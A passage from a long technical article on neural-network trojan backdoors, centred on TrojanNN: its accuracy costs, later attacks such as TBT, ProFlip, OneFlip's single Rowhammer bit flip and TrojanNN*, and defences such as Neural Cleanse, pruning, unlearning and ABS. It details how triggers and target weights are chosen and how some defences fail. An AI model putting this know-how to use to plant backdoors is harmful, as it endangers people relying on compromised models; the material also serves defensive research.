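So many exact ties suggest that the features came from a layer that retraining hardly affected. FC6 features, for example, would be identical before and after retraining, so testing them could not reveal damage to FC7 and FC8. Liu and colleagues don't name the layer, and the three exceptions are evidence against a completely frozen layer, unless those runs differed in some other way.

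Liu and colleagues adapted the age network to classify gender. The new classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 76.2% when they started from the trojaned version and 76.7% when they started from the original. A user who adapts a trojaned network to a new task may therefore see almost no loss of accuracy.

### The variant that beat the original

The variant that also retrains on the public dataset, which Liu and colleagues later used for scoring, matched or beat the original network every time:

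| Network | Original | Trojaned variant | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 79.6% | 1.6 |
| Speech recognition | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Age recognition | 55.8% | 63.7% | 7.9 |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 79.3% | 0.3 |
| VGG16 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 2.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.0% | 69.3% | 0.3 |

Liu and colleagues call the models whose accuracy rose overfitted, meaning that they have become better at classifying examples from that dataset but not necessarily new ones. They argue that the higher score might still attract users, since somebody who compares two networks on this one dataset may choose the trojaned copy.

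Raising the score lowered the face trigger's success rate on original data to 67.2%. The comparison also lacks a control, an original network retrained on the same data without a trigger. Such a network might have gained more than 1.6 points, which would mean that the implant reduced accuracy and the extra training hid the loss. A user who tests the model on photographs they collected themselves can avoid being misled by the higher score.

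### What other researchers measured

*Neural Cleanse* reports clean accuracies for the two trojaned face networks that Liu and colleagues released: 70.8% with the square trigger and 71.4% with the watermark, compared with 77.2% for the original network. These losses of 6.4 and 5.8 percentage points are more than twice the headline figure. The loss for the square is the same as in the original study. Chen, Fu and colleagues give the same two accuracies in *DeepInspect*, so they probably did not measure them separately.

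In the same study, the BadNets attack reduced clean accuracy less, by 0.3 to 2.6 points across four networks. The largest loss was on a network that recognises 65 people and had only 5,850 training images. These networks were different from Liu and colleagues', so the comparison is rough.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, compared the two attacks on the same network, an image classifier called VGG-16. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers:

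| | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | SVHN: clean accuracy | SVHN: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.42% | – | 99.56% | – |
| TrojanNN | 88.16% | 93.71% | 75.32% | 75.50% |
| BadNets | 87.91% | 99.80% | 98.95% | 99.98% |

On CIFAR-10, TrojanNN lost 3.3 points of accuracy, slightly less than BadNets. On SVHN it lost 24.2 points, and the trigger failed on a quarter of the stamped images even though it covered 14% of each.

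This result is weak evidence about retraining on recovered inputs, because Rakin and colleagues left out that step and the smoothing. They instead gave the attacker real images, 128 from the CIFAR-10 test set and 896 from the SVHN test set. They attribute BadNets' better results to its access to the full training data.

Rakin and colleagues' version of TrojanNN may also have been more restricted than the original. It changed 5,120 weights, exactly the number in a last layer with 512 inputs and ten labels, while BadNets changed 11 million and the original face attack retrained about 27.5 million. Rakin and colleagues' own attack, which alters only 150 weights in the last layer, lost about as much accuracy on SVHN as TrojanNN did, so the restriction to one layer is a plausible cause of the loss. They suggest another possible cause. The important features of a house number vary in position,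 so a trigger in a fixed place may suit some labels better than others.

Tests with plenty of real data show much smaller losses. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, a common platform for comparing backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.4% without an attack, 95.3% with BadNets and 95.2% with TrojanNN. In a harder test, they used a 3 × 3 pixel trigger at 80% transparency. When they retrained a finished network, TrojanNN lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and succeeded 91.5% of the time. When they trained the trojaned network from scratch, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and succeeded 98.9% of the time.

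A 3 × 3 trigger covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, yet it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs far less than Liu and colleagues' 4% trigger did on the face network. The most likely reason is the training data. Pang and colleagues retrain much as in BadNets, on real images with some stamped ones mixed in, and their default setting for BadNets stamps only 1% of the data. In Liu and colleagues' retraining set, half the examples carry the stamp, and a single unrecognisable picture represents each person. CIFAR-10 also has only ten labels, which probably makes accuracy easier to keep.

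Some of the accuracy losses in *TrojanZoo* are small because the experiments capped them. When Pang and colleagues varied the trigger's size and transparency, they limited the optimisation so that no attack lost more than 3 points of clean accuracy, or 5 for single-pixel triggers. They also varied the share of stamped training inputs within the 3-point limit. For every attack, accepting a small loss of clean accuracy led to a disproportionately large increase in the attack's success.

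*Prompting the Unseen* (2024) gives similar figures for CIFAR-10. A ResNet18 trojaned with TrojanNN had a clean accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 93.7% for a clean ResNet18. On the smaller MobileNetV2, accuracy was 90.1% with the trojan and 90.6% without it. The trigger worked every time on both networks. The trojaned ResNet18's 0.2-point lead is probably chance variation between training runs, since a trojan has no obvious way to improve a network.

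Results like these often assume a more powerful attacker than the one in the original study. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compiled *BackdoorBench*, a suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences, and class TrojanNN among the attacks that require control of both the training process and the training data, although Liu and colleagues' attacker controls neither. The closest independent test without the original training data is still Lv and colleagues' retraining on photographs of strangers, which used a different loss function and left VGG-FACE with a clean accuracy of 76.85%.

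### What an average can hide

A loss of 3 points on the speech network could be spread across all ten digits or, if the test had equally many recordings of each, come entirely from one digit whose accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. Liu and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for individual labels. Accuracy also counts a correct answer the same whether the network's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99, so Pang and colleagues separately measure average confidence in the correct label.

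Liu and colleagues show which wrong answers the face network gave. The original network's errors were spread almost evenly over the labels, but the target label stood out among the trojaned network's errors. Those errors matter more than ordinary ones because the network mistakes people for the target without any trigger. If the test had one photograph of each person, a loss of 2.6 points would be about 68 people. If the network mistook even half of them for A.J. Buckley, a door that opens for Buckley would also open for 34 other people.

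The pattern isn't universal. According to *Neural Cleanse*, backdoors can affect ordinary inputs in unexpected ways that differ between networks, and in a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, errors did not reliably concentrate on the target label. The choice of target may also matter. In Rakin and colleagues' own attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 80.89% to 91.68% depending on which of the ten labels they chose. Liu and colleagues don't compare different targets.

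The age network has the smallest loss of accuracy, 0.2 points, but this figure understates the damage more than the other networks' figures do. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the network chose either the right age range or a neighbouring one. That rate fell from 89.1% to 80.6%, so errors of more than one range rose from 10.9% of faces to 19.4%. The network gave almost as many exact answers as before, but many of its near misses had become large errors. A bias towards the target label could explain this. In Liu and colleagues' example, the target is the youngest range, 0 to 2, so any adult the network wrongly assigns to it is off by several ranges.

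## How did later attacks build on the method?

The original face attack retrained about 27.5 million weights to link one neuron to one label. Some later attacks keep the computed trigger but change far fewer weights, in one case only one. Others compute the trigger and the weights together, so each can adapt to the other.

### Choosing neurons by their gradient

Rakin and colleagues designed Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT) for an attacker who alters a network already in use by changing individual bits of its weights in the computer's memory. Each extra bit makes the attack harder, so the attacker wants to change as few as possible.

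TBT changes only the last layer, where each neuron connects directly to the labels. The attacker runs a batch of real, labelled images through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight leading to the target label. The attacker then selects the neurons whose weights have the largest gradients, ignoring sign.

With cross-entropy loss, a single image contributes the following to the gradient for neuron j and target label A:

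∂L/∂w(j,A) = (p_A − y_A) · aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, and p_A − y_A is again the network's confidence in A minus the correct value of 1 or 0. An image the network classifies correctly with near-certainty adds almost nothing, so a few difficult images can dominate the ranking. TrojanNN's rule adds up a neuron's incoming weights instead of using images. Neither rule considers the trigger's position.

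The next step is almost the same as in TrojanNN. The attacker holds the weights fixed, sets everything outside the trigger to zero, and uses gradient descent to bring the activations of all the selected neurons as close as possible to 10.

The attacker then retrains only the weights that connect the selected neurons to the target label, one weight per neuron. As in TrojanNN, plain images keep their own labels and stamped images get the target label, but the attacker uses real images instead of recovered ones.

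### Fewer changes, but less accuracy

Rakin and colleagues tested networks that store each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step size. The number of bits that change is a poor measure of how far a weight moves. Raising a weight from 3 (00000011) to 4 (00000100) changes three bits, while raising it from 3 to 67 (01000011) changes only one.

With a trigger covering 9.76% of the image, they obtained these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

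| Weights changed | Bits changed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.54% | 79.70% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.28% | 91.93% |
| 48 | 173 | 81.80% | 89.45% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.09% | 93.23% |
| 145 | 623 | 89.38% | 93.41% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.23% | 95.62% |

The 84-bit version highlighted in the abstract changes fewer than one in a million of the network's 88 million weight bits and succeeds about 92% of the time. The abstract doesn't mention that this version lowers clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.28%, which more than doubles the network's errors. The 413-bit version lowers clean accuracy by only 2.8 points, so it is the more realistic choice for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

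A larger trigger also reduces the loss of clean accuracy, as in TrojanNN's face results. With about 145 changed weights, enlarging the trigger from 6.25% to 11.82% of the image raised clean accuracy from 77.24% to 90.56% and attack success from 89.40% to 95.97%.

The trigger's position also mattered. For one target label, moving the trigger from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 81.88% to 90.40% and attack success from 84.94% to 96.44%. For another label, the centre worked best. Using the same corner for every target label therefore explains some of the large differences between labels in TBT's results.

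In Rakin and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, TBT changed 150 weights and their restricted version of TrojanNN changed 5,120. On CIFAR-10, TBT had a clean accuracy of 86.34% and an attack success rate of 93.15%, both slightly lower than TrojanNN's. It was also slightly behind on both measures on SVHN, so these results contradict their description of TBT as the stronger attack. TBT's advantage is that it came close to TrojanNN's results with 34 times fewer changed weights.

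### From 84 bits to one

TBT retrains the weights first and counts the changed bits afterwards. It changes about four bits per retrained weight, which is also the average difference between two random 8-bit numbers, so there was room to reduce the number. In *ProFlip*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) also start from important last-layer neurons and a computed trigger, but they search progressively for the bits to change. They report needing 28 to 34 times fewer bits than the best earlier attack for the same success.

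*ROBBIN* (2026), a later attack of this kind, lists 84 bits for TBT and 12 for ProFlip, only a sevenfold reduction. The larger ratio would fit a comparison with TBT's 413-bit version. *ROBBIN* also points out that both attacks assume the attacker can change any bit, which real memory doesn't allow.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one. Their attack, OneFlip, reverses the usual order by first choosing the weight to alter and then computing a trigger for the neuron that feeds it.

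In OneFlip's illustration, the trigger raises this neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, and the changed bit raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron then contributes 10 · 1.5 = 15 to the target label's score. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in Liu and colleagues' simplified network, except that OneFlip doesn't lower any other weights to compensate.

### Why one bit can be enough

OneFlip targets networks that store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Such a number consists of a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a fraction:

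value = ± 2^(exponent − 127) · (1 + fraction)

For 0.75, the exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the fraction is 0.5. Flipping the last exponent bit gives 127 (01111111) and doubles the value to 1.5. Flipping the first instead would give about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would wreck the network.

The attacker therefore looks for positive weights whose exponent starts with a 0 and has exactly one other 0. Changing that other 0 to a 1 gives an exponent of 127, which makes the weight at least 1 and less than 2. A weight between 0.5 and 1 doubles, one between 0.25 and 0.5 quadruples, and one between 0.0625 and 0.125 grows sixteenfold. Weights between 0.125 and 0.25 don't qualify, because their exponent, 01111100, has two zeros after the first.

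In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 789 of the 5,120 weights qualified, with at least 69 for every label. An attacker can therefore choose any target label and still have many weights to try.

Because the changed weight is normally limited to 2, the trigger has to produce a high activation to make a large contribution to the target label. A weight of 10 would need an activation of only 1.5 to contribute 15, but changing a single bit can't normally produce a weight that large. A high activation also affects every other label the neuron feeds. With an activation of 10, a label whose weight is 0.3 gains 3 while the target gains 15. The attack works because most weights lie between −1 and 1, so the changed weight is usually the neuron's largest.

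### Computing OneFlip's trigger

Li and colleagues compute the trigger on real images instead of an empty background. They stamp it with

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ holds the trigger's colours and m determines how strongly each pixel shows them. Gradient descent adjusts both. The loss rewards a high activation of the chosen neuron relative to the other neurons in its layer, and a penalty on the total of m keeps the trigger faint. In TrojanNN, the attacker fixes the mask and its transparency in advance.

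Using real images also lets the search account for how the rest of the picture affects the neuron. TrojanNN can't do this because it searches on an empty image.

Li and colleagues discard a weight if changing it lowers accuracy on the attacker's clean samples by more than 0.1%, and they discard a combination of weight and trigger unless it works on every stamped sample. Across four networks, including a vision transformer, the remaining combinations had an average attack success rate of 99.6% on test data and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. These averages cover only the combinations an attacker would pick, and most eligible weights may do worse.

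Neither the trigger nor the changed weight does much alone:

| Dataset | Labels | Trigger only | Changed weight only | Both | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% | 44.15% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% | 34.38% |

The last column shows a pattern that Li and colleagues computed to produce the target label directly in an unaltered network. It succeeds more often than OneFlip's trigger alone because it targets the label itself, while OneFlip's trigger targets a neuron that has little influence on the label until the weight changes. Liu and colleagues' attempt to excite the output neuron directly had a similar limitation.

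The bit counts exaggerate OneFlip's lead over TBT. When Li and colleagues adapted TBT to 32-bit weights, it changed about 2,051 bits on CIFAR-10 and succeeded 96.86% of the time. Even a small adjustment to a 32-bit weight alters many low-order bits in its fraction, so most of those bit changes probably had little effect.

Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, extended the approach to quantized models, which store weights as small whole numbers. Their attack, SOLEFLIP, had an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

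In the 8-bit format that TBT uses, flipping the sign bit of −1 gives 127, the highest value available. The step size is set so that 127 represents the largest weight already in the layer, so flipping one bit can match that weight but can't exceed it. OneFlip, by contrast, can make a weight larger than any other in the layer.

Flipping one bit may not be enough for every network, since *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes OneFlip's result as holding for "some models". Li and colleagues themselves consider the practical risk low, because the attacker needs a copy of the network's weights and has to run a program on the same machine as the network.

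### When the attacker can barely change the weights

Computing the trigger matters most when the attacker has little control over the weights. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor while a network is being converted to low-precision weights, by influencing how the weights are rounded. On a ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights, the attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time with a computed trigger of size 6, but only 43% of the time with a trigger of size 10 that wasn't computed.

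By contrast, Lv and colleagues retrained their network more freely, and an ordinary square worked as well as a computed trigger once it was large enough. Retraining can make a network respond to an ordinary pattern, while changing a single bit or the rounding can only strengthen an existing response.

In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) trigger a backdoor without adding a pattern to the input. They train a network to respond to a particular disturbance in its internal values, then cause that disturbance on a small processor, for example with an electromagnetic pulse. The attacker changes the internal values directly instead of finding pixels that excite an internal neuron, as TrojanNN does, but needs physical access to the device.

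### Optimising the trigger and the weights together

TrojanNN computes the trigger once and then adapts the weights to it. In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2020), Pang, Ji and colleagues instead optimise the trigger and the weights together. An attacker can make a network give the wrong answer by changing the input, which makes the attack easier to see, or by changing the network, which may spoil its answers to other inputs. A backdoor attack does both, so the attacker must choose how much to change each.

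For a trigger with colours r and mask m, and a network f with weights θ, they minimise

E[ℓ(f(x ∘ (1 − m) + r ∘ m; θ), A)] + λF(m) + νS(θ)

The first term is the average loss on stamped inputs with target label A. F measures how large and opaque the trigger is, and S measures how much accuracy the network loses on ordinary inputs. The attacker sets λ and ν. A high λ makes the trigger fainter or smaller, and a high ν keeps the network closer to its normal behaviour.

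The same framework covers simpler attacks. If the attacker can't change the network and there is only one input, the result is an ordinary adversarial example. If the attacker can't change the input, they have to make the network misclassify it by altering the weights.

The best trigger and the best weights depend on each other, so solving for both at once is difficult. Pang and colleagues therefore start with TrojanNN's trigger and alternate between improving the trigger with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the trigger fixed. They call the result TrojanNN*.

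A small example shows what this can gain. Suppose one pixel excites neuron 1 and another excites neuron 2, each with a weight of 1, and the trigger may have a length of 10, so the squares of its two values add up to 100. A trigger aimed only at neuron 1 is (10, 0). Neuron 2 already has a weight of 1 to the target label. If retraining gives neuron 1 a weight of 1.5 to that label, the trigger adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the label's score.

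With those weights, the best trigger of the same length is now about (8.3, 5.5) rather than (10, 0), and it adds 18. If 15 is enough, the attacker can reduce both weights by about a sixth, which disturbs ordinary inputs less. A method that computes the trigger only once can't make this improvement.

Pang and colleagues give a different reason for expecting a gain. They write that retraining may change which neurons the trigger activates, making the original trigger less suitable. This can happen if the attacker retrains the whole network, but not at the selected neuron in the attack Liu and colleagues describe, because they freeze every layer up to that neuron.

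### How much joint optimisation gains

Pang and colleagues report the following examples for a fixed trigger size and transparency:

| Dataset | Trigger width as a share of image width | Transparency | TrojanNN*'s lead in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.4 | 70% | 39 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 20% | 36 points |

These gains are large, but they come from individual settings that the paper picks out as examples. The success criterion is also stricter than usual, because an attack counts only if the network's confidence in the target label exceeds 0.95. If TrojanNN produced the target label with a confidence of 0.8, that would count as a failure here but as a success in most other studies. Pang and colleagues also gave both attacks the original training data, so the figures don't show how much joint optimisation would help an attacker with only recovered inputs.

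Attacks on single images provide more general evidence. On a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, changing only the input gave an average confidence of about 0.25 in the attacker's label, and changing only the network gave about 0.4. Changing both, within the same limits, gave more than 0.8.

On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the input change that an input-only attack would need cut the network's loss of accuracy on other inputs by about half. Halving the loss matters little in practice, because changing only the network lowered accuracy by an average of 0.27% at a required confidence of 0.9.

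Pang and colleagues explain this trade-off geometrically. To change an image's label without altering the image, the attacker has to push out the boundary between two labels until it encloses that image. This also changes the label of every ordinary input inside the resulting bulge. If the attacker also moves the image slightly towards the boundary, a smaller bulge is enough.

They model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere. By their formula, the volume of a shallow cap in d dimensions is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2. In 50 dimensions, lowering the cap by 5% leaves 0.95^25.5 ≈ 27% of its volume. The calculation assumes two labels, a spherical bulge and evenly spread inputs, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size in a real network.

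Other attacks optimise the trigger and the weight changes together while limiting how many bits change. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) allows only about one changed bit in each page, or small block, of memory. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) treats each weight bit as a 0-or-1 variable and optimises these bits together with the changes to the image. The image changes are faint noise and small shifts in pixel positions, which make the trigger harder to see than a stamp.

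### What data each attack needs

Most of these attackers need some real data, although several of the papers emphasise that they don't need the training set:

| Attack | Real data from the network's task | What the attacker uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | None | – |
| TBT | 128 images for CIFAR-10, 896 for SVHN, 768 for ImageNet | Choosing neurons and retraining weights |
| OneFlip | 1,024 clean samples per dataset | Choosing the weight and computing the trigger |
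| TrojanNN* | The original training set | Optimising the trigger and the weights |

Li and colleagues classify TBT, ProFlip, OneFlip and three similar attacks as ones where the attacker has the network's weights and a small set of clean samples, but no training data. This is a weaker claim than TrojanNN's, because an attacker with even a few real samples can see how the network behaves on ordinary inputs. OneFlip relies on such samples to reject weights that would lower clean accuracy if changed. TrojanNN's recovered inputs are poorly suited to that check because the attacker computed them so that the network would classify them confidently.

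This matters more for some networks than for others. Anyone can photograph cars and cats, so 128 pictures of everyday objects are easy to get. Clean samples are harder to get for a network that recognises private individuals or reads medical scans. For a network with as many labels as VGG-FACE, 1,024 samples would be less than one photograph per person.

OneFlip may need fewer samples than its main experiments used. Li and colleagues tested 32 to 4,096 samples on CIFAR-10 and found that using more raised the neuron's activation only slightly and had little effect on how visible the trigger was. But they don't report how a small set affects the choice of weight. With 32 samples, one extra error lowers measured accuracy by about 3 points, so the attacker couldn't detect a loss of 0.1%.

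*DBIA* (2021), an attack on vision transformers that also needs no original data, criticises TrojanNN for recovering an image for every label, which it says would take too much computation for a model with 30,000 labels. At the face network's rate of just under two minutes per label, the recovery alone would take about 40 days on Liu and colleagues' laptop, and longer for a larger model. TrojanNN retrains only the layers after the selected neuron, although *DBIA* also criticises it for retraining every parameter.

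*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* avoids using the training set by changing the attacker's goal. The attack makes the network assign one chosen kind of unstamped input to the target label. The attacker can collect examples of that input without knowing anything about the training data, but can no longer change the network's answer for an arbitrary photograph by stamping it.

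An attacker might also combine OneFlip with TrojanNN's recovered inputs. The attacker needs only the network to find the eligible weights, and could use the recovered inputs as backgrounds when searching for a trigger. Li and colleagues don't test this combination, and the attacker would still have no reliable way to check clean accuracy before changing the bit.

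## Can the implant be detected, or removed by further training?

Liu and colleagues propose examining a network's mistakes as one defence against their own attack. The attack's retraining makes the network more likely to give the target label in general, so its wrong answers should concentrate on that label instead of spreading over many. In the face network, wrong answers were spread almost evenly across labels before the attack, but afterwards the target, label 14, stood out.

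For the face network, the check might need only a few hundred photographs. Suppose the network gets a quarter of its answers wrong and mistakes 1.3% of people for the target, a rate equal to half its loss in accuracy. On 400 photographs, it would make about 100 mistakes, and in about five of them it would choose the target. If a clean network's 100 mistakes were spread at random over the 2,622 labels, the chance of any label receiving five would be less than one in half a million.

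Real mistakes aren't random, though. Some people look like many others, so even a clean network may wrongly give a few names too often. Liu and colleagues' chart can't rule this out because it groups the labels about 220 at a time.

The check is less useful for a network with few labels. The sentence network has only two, so whenever it misclassifies a negative sentence it labels it "positive", with or without a trojan. An attacker who preserves clean accuracy, for example by using a large trigger, leaves few extra mistakes to count. The check also failed on the trojaned traffic-sign network in *Neural Cleanse*.

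### Filtering the image

A user can also try to damage the trigger before it reaches the network. Feature squeezing, a defence against adversarial examples, simplifies each image, which may destroy a computed pattern while leaving the picture recognisable. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of feature squeezing on the face network.

Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. An ordinary image uses 8 bits, or 256 levels, for each of red, green and blue. Three bits allow 8 levels, and one bit allows 2. With a trigger covering 7% of the image at 30% transparency, the results were:

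| Bits per colour | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate on original data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no filter) | 71.75% | 83.65% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 92.55% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 96.65% |

The filter made the attack more reliable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned the trigger's pattern during retraining. Coarse colours probably also help by making the face harder to recognise, which lowers the correct label's score and makes it easier for the trigger to override.

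Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. A single pixel of 200 among eight pixels of 10 becomes 10, but the inside of a large plain block doesn't change. Before testing this filter, Liu and colleagues also retrained the network on blurred, unstamped images with wrong labels. They wanted smoothing to lower clean accuracy as well, so that users would be reluctant to apply the filter.

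| Window | Clean accuracy | Success on original data | Success on external data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68.95% | 86.2% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 67.35% | 72.2% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 65.4% | 62.65% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 59.9% | 52.1% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues describe the declines in clean accuracy and attack success as similar, but in the table, a 5 × 5 window lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points and attack success on people the network knows by 23.6 points. Smoothing is therefore a partial defence for known people and almost no defence for strangers. It might work better against an attacker who hasn't retrained the network to prepare for it, and not every attacker would accept the 2.8-point loss of clean accuracy that this extra retraining caused. They give no results for smoothing without the preparation.

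### Searching for a trigger, label by label

Neural Cleanse looks for the implant in the network itself, without any stamped inputs. In a trojaned network, a small pattern is enough to turn any input into the target label. Turning every input into some other label should take a much larger change. The defender therefore goes through the labels one at a time and, for each label t, computes a mask m and colours Δ that minimise

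ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean inputs x. The first term falls as more inputs receive the label t. The values in the mask lie between 0 and 1, and |m| is their sum, so it measures how many pixels the pattern covers. The search adjusts λ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the inputs.

Like the attacker, the defender holds the weights fixed and changes pixels. But the defender doesn't know the selected neuron, the trigger mask or the target label, so the defender must work from the network's output and try every label.

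The defender then looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose the sizes for five labels are 95, 100, 105, 110 and 30. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 70, so the median distance is 5. The defender multiplies this by 1.4826 to get about 7.41, then divides each label's distance by the result to get its anomaly index. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The label with size 30 has an index of 70 ÷ 7.41 ≈ 9.4. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

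*Neural Cleanse* tested the method on the two released face networks (square and watermark) and on four BadNets networks. All six had an index above 3, and all the clean versions had an index below 2. The method flagged the correct target label in all six, but it also wrongly flagged one other label in the square network and 23 in a BadNets network with 1,283 labels.

A full search of a network as large as VGG-FACE can take up to 17 days. The researchers shortened the search by stopping early for most labels and finishing it only for the most suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

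The detection method can miss large triggers. On the traffic-sign network, it missed BadNets triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because the recovered pattern was no longer unusually small. It could detect larger triggers in networks with more labels, up to 39% of the image in the network with 1,283 labels. The triggers in the released face networks cover 7% of the image, well below that limit.

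### A recovered trigger that doesn't match

On the BadNets networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. On the TrojanNN networks, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. It was also much smaller than the real trigger, with a size of 311 compared with 3,481 for the square and 574 compared with 3,598 for the watermark.

*Neural Cleanse* attributes the mismatch to how TrojanNN works. The attack strengthens the path from an existing neuron to the target label, so other patterns that excite this neuron can also produce the label. The attacker had to keep the trigger inside a chosen mask, but the defender's search can use any part of the image and may find a more compact trigger.

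The recovered and real triggers did excite some of the same neurons. The researchers measured the average activation of the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor in the second-to-last layer:

| Network | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN, square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| TrojanNN, watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |
| BadNets, handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
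| BadNets, traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |

The recovered trigger produced about half the activation of the real one on the TrojanNN networks, but almost 90% on the two BadNets networks.

This difference weakens defences that rely on the recovered trigger. One such defence is a filter that rejects inputs that activate the suspicious neurons too strongly. With its threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean inputs, the filter missed less than 1.63% of stamped inputs on every BadNets network, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two TrojanNN networks.

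Pruning is less effective against TrojanNN. The defender ranks neurons by how much more active they are when the recovered trigger is present, then sets the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero. On the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5 percentage points. On the TrojanNN square network, the same amount of pruning reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who can test only with the recovered trigger would wrongly conclude that pruning had removed most of the threat.

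### Unlearning the trigger

The *Neural Cleanse* researchers had much more success with retraining. They took 10% of the original training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of it, kept all the correct labels, and trained the network on this set for a single pass. As a comparison, they did the same with ordinary images only. The attack success rates with the real trigger were:

| Network | Before | Trained with the recovered trigger | Trained on ordinary images only |
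|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| TrojanNN, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Four BadNets networks | 97.0–99.9% | 0.1–6.7% | 93.3–95.7% |

Further ordinary training removes most or all of the TrojanNN trigger's effect, so the defender hardly needs to find the trigger. BadNets backdoors survive the same training almost intact. The researchers suggest this is because TrojanNN depends on a few highly tuned neurons, which training on clean inputs can reset, while BadNets changes every layer of the network.

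Another explanation is the training data. A BadNets network has already learned from thousands of real images, so training on more of them hardly changes its weights. TrojanNN's retraining used no real images, so they produce larger gradients, which can undo some of the attacker's changes. Further training on ordinary images raised the square network's clean accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, above the original network's 77.2%.

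But 10% of the VGG-FACE training data is about 262,000 photographs. The researchers found the amount of data generally made little difference, but many people who download a network have none of its training data. One substitute they could use is recovered inputs, which Chen, Zeng and colleagues used to remove backdoors.

### Exciting neurons one at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tries to detect the implant by looking for a neuron that can push almost any input towards one label, which is the kind of neuron TrojanNN's retraining creates. The method's full name, Artificial Brain Stimulation, comes from the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the effect. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the TrojanNN paper.

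The defender runs one clean image per label through the network and records the activations. Then the defender takes one neuron at a time, tries many activation values for it while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and observes every label's score. In the simplified network from the earlier examples, raising the selected neuron from 0.1 to 10 adds almost 10 to the target label's score, whichever image the defender started with.

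An ordinary neuron can also raise a label's score, so the ranking uses two precautions. For each label, it takes the smallest rise over all images that don't already belong to that label. It then subtracts the second-highest label's rise from the highest one's:

score of a neuron = largest rise − second-largest rise

Suppose a neuron raises label A by 9, 8 and 10 on three images and label B by 1, 7 and 6. Its smallest rise is 8 for A and 1 for B, so its score is the difference, 7. A neuron that detects a feature common to both labels, such as fur, might raise both by about 8 and would score close to 0.

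ABS then tests the ten highest-ranked neurons by computing a small input pattern for each. The pattern has to excite the chosen neuron strongly while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. This is nearly the same as TrojanNN's trigger search. It filters out false candidates because most ordinary neurons share inputs with many others, so no pattern can excite them separately. Finally, the defender stamps the pattern on clean images that the search didn't use and counts how many change to the suspected target label.

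On three networks released by the TrojanNN researchers, two for faces and one for age, the recovered pattern changed the classification of 100% of the test images. On the clean versions, the best patterns changed 10% for the face network and 38% for the age network. Scanning a face network took about five hours, almost all of it spent stimulating neurons.

ABS also found that about eight of the ten candidates in the face networks worked almost equally well. This fits the earlier evidence that a trigger for one neuron also excites others, and that retraining can use those neurons too.

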